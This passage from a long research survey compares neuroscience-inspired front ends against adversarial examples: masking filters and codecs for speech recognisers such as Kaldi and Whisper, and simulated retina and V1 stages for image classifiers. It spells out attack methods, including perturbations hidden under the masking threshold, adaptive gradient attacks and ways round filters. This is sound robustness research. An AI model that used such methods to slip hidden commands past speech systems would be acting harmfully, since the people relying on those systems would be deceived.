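The study doesn't show that cortical filters rule out inaudible attacks, which was the original hope. Even at 25 dB, the noise was audible as a hiss like an "s" or "f", but that was true for both networks. Kavalerov and colleagues were looking for highly effective noise and left quieter attacks to future work. They also tested only universal perturbations, and a model that resists these can still do badly against an attack made for one recording, as the results for Whisper base show.

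The mechanism is also unclear. The network receives the original spectrogram alongside the cortical features, because the filters lose some fine detail. During training, dropout randomly blanks 90% of the spectrogram. Dropout is normally switched off once training ends, so the deployed classifier would receive the full spectrogram, including any perturbation in it. If so, the filters can't be protecting the system by removing the attack. The network may instead have learned to rely less on an input that was usually missing. Training an ordinary detector with the same dropout but no cortical filters would test this.

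### Current speech models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated either study or tested these features in a current large speech model. The largest network that Shah and Raj attacked has 104 million parameters. Difference of gammatones would be easy to compute for a model like Whisper, but Whisper learned from log-mel features, so using the new input would require retraining, which few groups outside large companies could afford.

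Recent work on defending speech systems has focused on methods other than auditory-inspired features. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists defences for speech recognisers that detect adversarial recordings, alter the input with compression or smoothing, clean it with a diffusion model, or compare several transcripts. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tests volume changes, noise reduction and a neural audio codec against an attack on an audio language model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests its attack on Whisper against defences that include adversarial training, diffusion cleaning and voting. An auditory front end could easily be added to any of these comparisons.

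## Does deleting the sound that people cannot hear remove the attack?

An MP3 encoder saves space partly by discarding sound that louder sound would hide. A speech recogniser normally receives that hidden sound, so an attacker can add a perturbation to it that people won't notice. An obvious defence is to delete the hidden sound before it reaches the recogniser. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum helped develop both the attack and the defence.

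### Attacks hidden under louder sound

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser. They used MP3's model of hearing to calculate the masking threshold, and kept the perturbation below or close to it. The attack made Kaldi transcribe a sentence of their choice in up to 98% of cases, and took less than two minutes for a ten-second recording. They fed the files directly to Kaldi, without using a loudspeaker or microphone.

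In a soundproofed room, 22 people transcribed original and attacked recordings through headphones. Their word error rates were almost identical, at 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. When they heard some of the perturbations without the recordings, they recognised no speech. In a second test, listeners compared the sound quality of each version with the original and usually rated the attacked versions lower, so they could often hear a difference.

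Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, got closer to an inaudible attack. Their target was Lingvo, which uses a neural network for the whole task. They first found a small perturbation that produced the sentence they wanted, then adjusted it to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{net}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta(k),\, 0\big).$$

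The first term measures how far the transcript is from the target. In the second, $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation in frequency bin $k$, $\theta(k)$ is the masking threshold there, $K$ is the number of bins, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty applies only above the threshold, so the perturbation can be as loud as the threshold in each bin without being penalized.

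The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. Online listeners wearing headphones reported noise in 23% of attacked clips and 19% of clean ones, a difference that was not significant. When they heard both versions, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

None of these perturbations worked in simulated rooms with echoes. Qin and colleagues made more robust ones that succeeded about half the time, but people heard noise in 83% of those clips, against 6% of clean ones. *Imperio* (2019) attacked Kaldi through real loudspeakers, in rooms the attacker knew nothing about. It also suggested countering such attacks by recognising speech from only the parts of the signal that people can perceive.

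### How Dompteur filters the sound

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, built that countermeasure into Kaldi (*dompteur* is French for "tamer"). It works as follows:

1. For each short frame $n$ and frequency $k$, measure the strength of the sound, $S(n,k)$, and calculate the masking threshold, $H(n,k)$.
2. Delete everything that doesn't exceed the threshold by more than a margin $\Phi$, by multiplying the sound by the mask

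$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. Discard frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech.
4. Train the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech, in this case 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*.

With $\Phi = 0$, the filter deletes sound that the hearing model classes as inaudible. If the margin is 12 dB, it also deletes audible sound, up to about four times the threshold in amplitude.

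The ordinary recogniser had a WER of 5.90% on clean speech. The band-pass filter alone improved this to 5.55%. With both filters, the WER was 6.10% at $\Phi = 0$ and 7.83% at $\Phi = 14$.

Retraining made a large difference. The ordinary recogniser's WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when Eisenhofer and colleagues gave it masked speech, while the retrained one's rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% on unmasked speech. They conclude that ordinary recognisers rely on sound people can't hear. That's plausible, but some of the ordinary recogniser's increase may have come from the gaps that the filter leaves in the spectrum, which it had never seen in training.

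### The attack that took the filter into account

Eisenhofer and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the system and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attacker had to make the system transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They first tried the original attack, which hides its noise below the masking threshold. It failed every time because the filter deleted that noise.

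They then ran an adaptive attack, computing the gradient through both filters. The attack ran for up to 2,000 steps at each of four step sizes, and they kept the quietest successful perturbation for each recording. The table gives the average signal-to-noise ratio of those results, measured over 16-millisecond segments. A negative value means the perturbation had more energy than the speech.

| System under attack | Successful attacks (of 50) | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
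|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without hiding | 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with hiding | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 0$ | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 6$ | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 9$ | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 12$ | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 14$ | 0 | – |

Deleting only the inaudible sound did not stop the adaptive attack on any recording. The attacker needed 5.4 dB more noise than the hidden attack on ordinary Kaldi, and only 2.4 dB more than the attack without hiding. Most of Dompteur's protection comes from the margin, which deletes sound that people can hear. The paper's headline result, an average increase in noise of 24.33 dB, compares the 37 successful hidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi with only two successful attacks at $\Phi = 12$.

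The results for music were weaker still. At $\Phi = 0$, all 50 attacks hidden in music succeeded, compared with 45 on ordinary Kaldi without hiding, and the noise was about 3 dB quieter. At $\Phi = 12$, three attacks succeeded, with an average ratio of 1.94 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that music generally gives higher ratios and the attacked music sounded about as distorted as the attacked speech. But an attacker can often choose the recording, so the defence has to work for music too.

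The attack failed completely at $\Phi = 14$, but a successful input still exists, so the search must have got stuck. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace the recording with someone speaking the command, as Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge.

The way they computed the gradient suggests why. They multiplied it by the same mask $M$, so it is zero wherever the filter has deleted the sound. It therefore doesn't reflect that making a deleted sound slightly louder would bring it back, or that adding a loud tone would raise the threshold around the tone and delete some of the original speech. At $\Phi = 9$, the smallest step size succeeded on 4 recordings and the largest on 23, which is consistent with large steps sometimes crossing thresholds that the gradient doesn't reflect.

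Eisenhofer and colleagues note that the attack had converged, but a search also stops improving when it gets stuck. The next test should replace the mask's abrupt step with a smooth curve in the backward pass. Until someone tries this, the results for large margins are best read as upper bounds on the protection.

### Is it enough that people can hear the attack?

Eisenhofer and colleagues accept that adversarial perturbations will always exist and try to push them into the audible range, where an attack "loses much of its malicious impact". This argument depends on the recogniser and on someone being present, hearing the perturbation and realising that something is wrong.

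The study's listening test covers only part of this. In it, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of six versions of each clip: the original, four attacked versions and a deliberately noisier one. They gave lower ratings to the attacks on Dompteur. The main statistical test checked only for a difference among the six ratings, which the original and the deliberately noisy version would almost have guaranteed. Still, there is little doubt that people can hear a perturbation with far more energy than the speech. But the participants knew they were judging sound quality and had the original for comparison, so the study didn't test whether someone going about their day would notice an attack.

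Forcing an attack to be audible gives no protection in an empty house. But an attacker could simply play the spoken command there, so this is a weakness of voice control in general and needs a different remedy, such as checking who is speaking. The problem is more specific to adversarial attacks when software processes recordings that nobody listens to. For example, someone might add noise to an upload so that a moderation system mistranscribes it.

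A perturbation that passes the filter could still be inaudible to someone in a noisy room. Dompteur calculates the masking threshold from the sound that reaches the microphone, but a person standing next to a running tap has a much higher threshold. The filter also uses an assumed loudness, because the playback volume of a recording isn't known in advance.

The argument is weakest when people hear noise but no command. When Schönherr and colleagues played only the perturbations, listeners could hear them, but nobody recognised speech in them. A family that hears hiss from the television has little reason to suspect that it contains a command to unlock the front door.

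Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, tested this kind of misjudgement with attacks on systems that identify people by voice. They argue that an attack can be audible as long as it is plausible, meaning that a listener believes it could have come from an ordinary source such as a bad phone line. After a short training session, 119 participants classed clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. Participants called genuine but noisy recordings abnormal 46% of the time. They called one type of attack normal about five percentage points more often than those recordings, even at a setting chosen to make the tampering obvious. They called an attack hidden in a song abnormal 94% of the time, because a song is out of place on a voice-authentication line.

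These attacks weren't aimed at Dompteur, and its strongest settings force the attacker to add noise that listeners would find harder to dismiss. But the study does show that people can hear a perturbation without recognising it as an attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the ultimate goal is for people to hear the attacker's command itself, but they leave this to future work. If a system achieved this, an adversarial recording would arouse about as much suspicion as a stranger speaking the command aloud.

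### Attacks enter the pipeline at different points

Travers and colleagues also look at the whole route from microphone to model. An attacker might alter the sound in the room, the digital file or the spectrogram, and each alteration can leave traces a defender can check for.

One attack confines its noise to the band from 7 to 8 kHz, where people hear less well. Real recording equipment removes much of this band, so a defender can filter it out with little loss. After 1,000 iterations of the attack, a speaker-identification model was 31.3% accurate without a filter, 79.3% with a 7 kHz low-pass filter and 92% with a 6.5 kHz one.

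The attack didn't take the filter into account, and an attacker who knew about it could use lower frequencies. Eisenhofer and colleagues saw this happen when they tested band-pass filters without masking. Narrowing the band hardly changed the amount of noise needed, because the attack put more of it into the frequencies that remained. But when they removed everything above 3,000 Hz, the attack succeeded on only 11 or 12 of 20 recordings, compared with 17 to 20 for wider bands.

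A different check detects attacks that alter the spectrogram directly. It works when software keeps both halves of a recording's frequency spectrum, which must mirror each other. The standard attacks on spectrograms break this symmetry, and Travers and colleagues caught all of them with one line of code. An attacker who knows about the check can preserve the symmetry, but this takes a larger perturbation and more computation.

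### Keeping only what changes slowly

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, started from the observation that adversarial noise often lies at high frequencies. They used slow feature analysis, which looks for the combination of inputs that changes least from one moment to the next. For each pair of neighbouring samples $x_0$ and $x_1$, they computed the values

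$$x_0,\quad x_1,\quad x_0^2,\quad x_0x_1,\quad x_1^2,$$

rescaled them to equal variance and removed the correlations between them, and then kept the single combination with the smallest average squared change. Some runs added a 7 kHz low-pass filter.

If the squared terms contribute little, the slowest combination is the sum of the two samples, which is a mild low-pass filter. At 16,000 samples per second, it would reduce the amplitude of a 4 kHz tone to 71% and that of a 7 kHz tone to 20%, relative to the lowest frequencies. The method may therefore be closer to ordinary filtering than its name suggests.

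They tested it on a small recogniser for spoken digits, using PGD to alter the audio so that the recogniser would output a different sequence of digits chosen by the attacker. The attack WER below compares the transcript with the attacker's sequence, so a higher figure means the attack failed more often.

| Processing before the recogniser | Clean WER | Attack WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% |
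| Low-pass filter | 0.80% | 44.32% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 43.50% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.14% |

The attack in the bottom row was probably not computed through the processing, though it appears to fail almost completely. When the same retrained networks were tested with the processing switched off, the attack WER for the network trained on both steps was only 9.99%. Training on slow features had not made that network any harder to fool, and the protection appeared only when the processing altered the finished perturbation. Pizarro and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and larger vocabularies to future work, and no later test of either seems to exist. The low-pass filter barely reduces accuracy on clean audio.

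### Detecting an attack instead of removing it

A detector can also use the same kinds of features to decide whether a recording is an attack, without cleaning it. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* trained a small network to label half-second blocks of sound as attacked or clean. The best features came from reversing the usual filter banks to give fine detail at high frequencies and little at low ones, the opposite of the ear. Speech has less energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation stands out there.

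The study scored each detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a random attacked block as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On white-box attacks without background noise, detectors using inverted mel features scored 0.98 and those using ordinary MFCCs scored 0.94. The gap was much larger when detectors were trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, with inverted mel features scoring 0.95 and MFCCs 0.58.

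Background noise greatly weakened detection. Inverted gammatone features had the best average AUC across noise types and levels, at 0.81. In babble, their AUC fell from 0.96 when the speech was 20 dB louder than the noise to 0.69 when the two were equally loud. In kitchen noise as loud as the speech, it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The attacks were designed to fool the recogniser but not to evade the detector, so an adaptive attack might evade detection more often, even in a quiet room.

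A perceptual filter deletes some of the evidence that helps to detect an attack. A system with both a filter and a detector would probably need to run the detector on the original recording and send only a filtered copy to the recogniser.

### Preprocessing defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tested simple filters, compression and learned methods of rebuilding the audio. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, suggests that a low-pass filter may be effective against attacks that suppress part of Whisper's output. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* reports that EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped its attack almost every time. Noise reduction stopped the attack completely when an iPhone had recorded it through the air, but when noise reduction was applied to the original file, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time. According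 to the paper, an attacker who knew about these defences could design a perturbation to get past them.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) made such a comparison in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. Like MP3, a neural codec is designed to discard detail while preserving how the recording sounds, though it isn't strictly a perceptual front end because its weights are learned. It replaces each short stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then uses further codebooks to correct the remaining error. Using fewer codebooks removes more detail.

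The defence looked strong against perturbations made without the codec. The attack raised Whisper's WER from 5.25% to 38.46%, and passing the audio through one of three neural codecs reduced it to between 8.94% and 11.07%. The conventional formats MP3 and Opus reduced it only to about 19%, and with another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, they increased the WER from 10.06% to about 17%. Both formats ran at very low bit rates, which remove much more than inaudible sound. The neural codecs seemed to work best with an intermediate number of codebooks, enough to preserve the speech but not the attack.

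Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Prescott and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. The first used the identity function as a stand-in, the method that had exposed Boytsov's front end. Here it was a weak attack and could make the codecs look more robust than they were. The second replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted blend of all of them:

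$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert r - e_j\rVert_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\lVert r - e_\ell\rVert_2^2/\tau)}.$$

$r$ is the value the codec must encode, $e_j$ is a codebook entry and $w_j$ is its weight. Lowering $\tau$ during the attack brings the blend closer to a single entry. The final test uses the real codec. This attack largely removed the advantage of the intermediate settings. Prescott and colleagues caution that a better schedule for $\tau$ might make the attack stronger.

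*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that alters speech features and then turns them back into sound with a vocoder. Whisper-small remained vulnerable to it under both preprocessing defences and adversarial training. If the vocoder puts the changes into the audible speech itself, a masking filter would have little to delete. However, nobody appears to have tested a filter like Dompteur's against this attack, or against any adaptive attack on a current recogniser.

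## Does simulating the retina and primary visual cortex help image classifiers?

VOneNet puts a simulated primary visual cortex (V1) between a photograph and an ordinary image classifier. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Neuroscientists have studied it more than any other visual area in primates, so VOneNet's designers could take most of the filter settings from published recordings instead of training them. Later designs put a simulated retina in front of the simulated cortex. Both kinds of front end make classifiers harder to fool with very small perturbations and slightly improve average accuracy on corrupted pictures. There is much less evidence that they work because they resemble the brain.

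### The correlation behind VOneNet

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) began by comparing 30 existing ImageNet classifiers with recordings of 102 neurons in macaque V1 responding to 450 pictures of textures and noise. They used the activity of each classifier's units to predict each neuron's responses, and measured how much of the variation the predictions explained. They also attacked every classifier with PGD.

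The classifiers that predicted the neurons' responses better also resisted the attack better, with a correlation of 0.85. Three of the 30 had undergone adversarial training. These three predicted the responses best, and the attack barely affected them. Without them, the correlation was still 0.73.

The correlation may exist because resembling V1 makes a network robust, but the resemblance could equally be a by-product of robustness, since adversarial training uses no brain data and still produced the networks that best predicted V1. VOneNet is a test of the first possibility, which is the more useful one, because it builds in the resemblance and its robustness can then be measured.

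### From pixels to simulated neurons

VOneNet replaces the first layers of a standard classifier with a fixed-weight block. The main version uses ResNet-50 as the classifier and passes a 224-by-224-pixel image through four stages.

The first stage is a bank of 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, and it responds strongly when the picture contains stripes or an edge of about the same width and angle:

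$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x' + \varphi),$$

$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the stripes, $f$ is their spatial frequency, $\varphi$ is their position within the patch, and the widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the patch. (The paper prints the cosine without $x'$, which would leave a patch with no stripes.) Dapello and colleagues drew the angles, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys. Each filter covers 25 by 25 pixels and is applied to only one of the three colour channels. ResNet-50's own first filters cover 7 by 7 pixels, so they vary much less in size.

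The second stage imitates two types of V1 neuron. Half of the filters feed simple cells, which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half feed complex cells, which combine two copies of the same filter with their stripes a quarter of a cycle apart:

$$C = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{C_{\varphi}^2 + C_{\varphi+\pi/2}^2}.$$

A complex cell's output hardly changes when an edge in the picture moves slightly, because one copy's response falls as the other's rises.

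In the third stage, the block adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response. This approximates how the number of times a real neuron fires varies between showings of the same picture. Finally, a trained bottleneck layer compresses the 512 channels into the 64 that the rest of ResNet-50 takes as input. The bottleneck and the remaining layers are trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

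The filter bank also discards some fine detail. Dapello and colleagues treat the image as covering 8 degrees of the visual field, which gives 28 pixels per degree. None of the filters responds most strongly to stripes finer than 5.6 cycles per degree, or one cycle every five pixels, although an image can contain stripes with a cycle of only two pixels. VOneNet therefore partly blurs the image, so its results should somewhat resemble those of a low-pass filter.

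### A large gain against very small attacks

VOneNet's accuracy fell by about four percentage points on clean images, rose by about one point on corrupted ones, and was far higher under white-box attack.

| ImageNet accuracy (Dapello and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | VOneNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| Common corruptions | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| White-box PGD, average of six budgets | 16.4% | 51.1% |

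The white-box budgets were tiny, and two of them were $L_\infty$ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, or a quarter of a brightness step and one full step. An ordinary image file can't store a quarter of a step, and the researchers acknowledge that a monitor would display many of the attacked pictures exactly like the originals. They chose the weaker budgets to reveal differences between ordinary networks, and made the stronger ones four times as large.

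VOneNet could withstand perturbations roughly four times as large as ResNet-50 could at the same accuracy. This is a real increase in the distance to the decision boundary, but ResNet-50's tolerance was very low to begin with. At a perturbation size of 1/255, VOneNet classified 30.3% of pictures correctly. A slightly modified version that another group trained was 1.2% accurate at 4/255, compared with 46.5% for the adversarially trained ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues tested.

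VOneNet's small average gain on corrupted pictures hides large changes in both directions:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | VOneNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.6% | 34.6% |
| Snow | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Contrast | 38.8% | 28.5% |
| Fog | 43.6% | 30.1% |

Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern with a plain low-pass filter. A designer choosing a front end for a car's camera might reasonably decide that losing 13 points in fog is too much.

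### Could VOneNet be hiding its gradient?

The noise in VOneNet makes a naive attack unreliable, so the model's white-box results depend on how carefully the researchers attacked it. Dapello and colleagues computed gradients through the whole system to the pixels. They also used Gaussian noise instead of simulating whole numbers of spikes, which keeps the gradient usable.

A short calculation shows why the attack also has to average over many draws of the noise. A unit with response $R$ outputs $R + \sqrt{R}\,z$, where $z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve. The slope that the attacker sees is

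$$1 + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{R}}.$$

VOneNet's units have a baseline activity of 0.073 spikes. Near that baseline, the random part of a unit's slope has a standard deviation of about 1.85, so it is often larger than the true slope of 1. Averaging over ten draws reduces the standard deviation to about 0.59.

With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, averaging over ten draws lowered VOneNet's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%. The researchers then searched for a stronger attack on 500 images. The best step size with 128 draws lowered accuracy from about 29% to 26%, and running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 64 lowered it by only about another half a percentage point. Restarting from several random points made no difference. At larger budgets, accuracy fell to zero, as expected.

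The main gap is the lack of a gradient-free attack. The nearest substitute was the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a picture the model already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean picture. It uses gradients mostly at the boundary rather than around the clean picture, so it could expose some forms of gradient masking. With the noise switched off, accuracy under this attack was nearly the same as under PGD.

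Dapello and colleagues also didn't try a stand-in gradient, the method that exposed Boytsov's smooth front end. But they made a serious effort to break their own model, and it still had 26% accuracy at a perturbation budget that left ResNet-50 with less than 1%. Masking is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Running Square Attack on the noise-free version would be an easy way to check.

### Which parts of the simulated cortex help?

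The researchers trained new versions of VOneNet, each with one part removed or changed. The figures below are changes in accuracy relative to the full model, in percentage points.

| Change to the front end | White-box | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly, not from measurements | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters for fine detail (above 2 cycles per degree) | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
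| No filters for coarse detail (below 2 cycles per degree) | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Simple cells only | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Complex cells only | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |

Removing the noise had a much larger effect than any of these, lowering white-box accuracy by 30.6 points.

The paper's claim that all the components work together is overstated. Simple cells clearly help with corrupted pictures, and complex cells with attacks. But drawing the filters from measured distributions made no detectable difference under attack, since the 0.4-point change was smaller than the variation between training runs.

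Removing the filters for fine detail gave the most informative result. Accuracy rose by about 7 points in all three kinds of noise and by 11.5 points under frosted-glass blur, but fell by a further 9.5 points in fog. A blurrier front end should have these effects. But accuracy under white-box attack also fell, so blurring can't fully explain VOneNet's resistance to attack.

The researchers also varied the number of filters. More filters improved accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures, but the versions with only 64 or 128 filters resisted attacks best. The researchers had chosen a large number of filters to cover the variety of real neurons, so this result casts some doubt on the idea that a fuller model of V1 resists attacks better.

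### Adding a retina

Before signals reach V1, they pass through the retina and a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) describes a fixed front end built to imitate both. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) expands that work and gives the formulas below.

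The block first adapts to the level of light. It subtracts the average brightness $\bar{x}$ from each pixel value $x$ and divides by that average:

$$x_{\text{LA}} = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\bar{x}}.$$

If the light doubles everywhere, $x$ and $\bar{x}$ both double and the output stays the same. The 2024 version used the average brightness around each pixel. For the 2025 version, an automatic search chose the size of this neighbourhood and kept enlarging it until it covered nearly the whole picture, so the researchers switched to a single average.

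Next come centre-surround filters, which compare a small spot with the area around it. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the filter's weight is

$$w(r) = e^{-r^2/r_c^2} - \frac{k_s}{k_c}\,e^{-r^2/r_s^2},$$

where $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is their relative strength. Shah and Raj's difference of gammatones follows the same plan for sound. The retinal block has only four channels. Three compare colours (red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow), and one responds to brightness alone.

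The last step is contrast normalisation, which divides each response by the typical strength of the responses nearby:

$$x_{\text{CN}} = \frac{x_{\text{DoG}}}{\big(c_{50}+\sqrt{x_{\text{DoG}}^2 * w_{\text{CN}}}\big)^{n}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{DoG}}$ is the output of the centre-surround filter, and $*\,w_{\text{CN}}$ means averaging over a bell-shaped neighbourhood. The constant $c_{50}$ keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero in blank areas, and $n$ sets the strength of the effect. The 2024 version applies this step only to the brightness channel, because the retinal cells that channel represents adjust more strongly to contrast.

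Piper and colleagues tested the 2024 design on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller benchmark made from ImageNet pictures, with two standard classifiers. They report relative gains in accuracy on corrupted pictures:

| Front end | With ResNet-18 | With VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Simulated retina | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Retina followed by V1 | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different overall figures of 12.3% for the retina and 18.5% for both. Relative gains look larger than they are when accuracy starts low. For a classifier that gets 28% of corrupted pictures right, a relative gain of 12.7% adds about 3.6 percentage points. On clean pictures, ResNet-18 kept 99.3% of its accuracy with the retinal front end and 96.0% with both front ends.

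The gains suggested that each stage of early vision contributes something different. However, the 2024 paper reports no tests with adversarial attacks, so its results don't measure adversarial robustness.

### The same design on full-size images, under attack

The 2025 version filled that gap. The researchers used full-size ImageNet pictures, added noise to the retinal stage as well as to V1, and attacked the complete system. They also tuned the retinal block automatically to match six average properties of neurons in the LGN. The match was close for the centre radius of colour-sensitive cells (0.041 degrees, against 0.042 in monkeys) but much worse for the radius over which a stimulus excites the cell (0.094 degrees, against 0.236).

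| ImageNet accuracy (Piper and colleagues, 2025) | ResNet-50 | With V1 | With retina and V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| Common corruptions | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Drawings, cartoons and other styles | 33.4% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ budget 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

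The retina stage helps most clearly against perturbations of 1/255, where adding it raises the V1 model's accuracy by 8.4 points. At 4/255, the combined front end still gives almost no protection. On corrupted images, the two stages together give a relative improvement of about 8% over ResNet-50, less than half the gain on Tiny ImageNet, and accuracy on clean images falls by five points.

Piper and colleagues summarise the results with a robustness score, which averages accuracy under attack, on corrupted images and on images with changed styles. The combined front end raises the score by 9.3 points. More than two-thirds of that increase comes from higher accuracy under attack, mostly against attacks with very small perturbation budgets. V1 alone accounts for 7.7 of the 9.3 points.

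The front end also helped with some changes of style, which was less expected. On pictures turned into coloured-pencil drawings, accuracy rose from 20.9% with ResNet-50 to 33.9% with both stages, but the front end gave no advantage on black-and-white sketches. The combined model also relied more on shape. When a picture had the shape of one object and the texture of another, and the model named one of the two, it chose the shape 48.9% of the time, compared with 18.8% for ResNet-50.

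The front ends failed most clearly on weather, with average accuracy in snow, frost, fog and altered brightness falling from 36.1% with ResNet-50 to 32.6% with V1 and 30.6% with both stages. This is surprising for a front end that adapts to light and contrast. The formula for light adaptation partly explains it, because it cancels a change that multiplies every pixel value but not one that adds to them. Fog adds light, which raises the average brightness and shrinks the differences that the block passes on. Contrast normalisation might have restored those differences, but removing it left accuracy in bad weather almost unchanged, at 30.4%.

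The block also blurs the picture, which Piper and colleagues say helps it suppress fine noise. In the colour channels, the centre of each filter has a radius of about 1.3 pixels. Before subtracting the surround, a filter of that size passes one-pixel stripes at about 3% of the strength of a broad patch of light, and two-pixel stripes at about a third. As with the gap-junction filter, an attacker who doesn't know about the front end would waste much of the perturbation on detail that the front end removes.

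In this case the attacker knew about both stages, and the researchers ran 64 steps of PGD through them, averaging over ten draws of the noise at each step. Increasing this to 64 draws on a smaller set of images lowered accuracy only slightly. They report no gradient-free or stand-in attack, which leaves the same gap as in the original VOneNet study. This model also adds a second source of noise and a division step, which could make the gradient harder to follow.

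The gains on corrupted pictures carried over to two other classifiers, but with larger losses on clean ones. With EfficientNet-B0, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 34.1% on corrupted pictures and fell from 68.1% to 61.4% on clean ones. With the smaller CORnet-Z, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on corrupted pictures and fell by 8.5 on clean ones.

### Two stages that do much the same job

Piper and colleagues also retrained the classifier with parts of the combined front end removed. The white-box figures from these experiments are averages over six small perturbation budgets, so they are much higher than the results at 1/255.

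| Front end | White-box | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 only | 50.5% | 40.4% | 72.9% |
| Retina only | 51.8% | 42.7% | 71.6% |
| Retina and V1 | 53.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% |
| Retina and V1, without contrast normalisation | 53.5% | 41.7% | 70.7% |
| Retina and V1, without the brightness channel | 54.0% | 42.2% | 70.3% |
| Retina and V1, without light adaptation | 55.1% | 40.4% | 69.8% |

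The simulated retina alone beats the full combination on clean and corrupted pictures and is only two points worse under attack. The two stages probably overlap, since both weaken fine detail, respond to local contrast and add noise. If they protected against different problems, removing the V1 stage should have hurt performance more. A designer who mainly wants robustness to corruptions could leave out the V1 stage and its 512 filters.

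Without the colour channels, the classifier receives only brightness information, and its clean accuracy falls to 60.7%. This version relied on shape over texture 77.8% of the time, far more often than the full model. It was still less accurate under attack and on corrupted pictures, so greater reliance on shape doesn't necessarily make a model more robust.

### Does biological accuracy matter?

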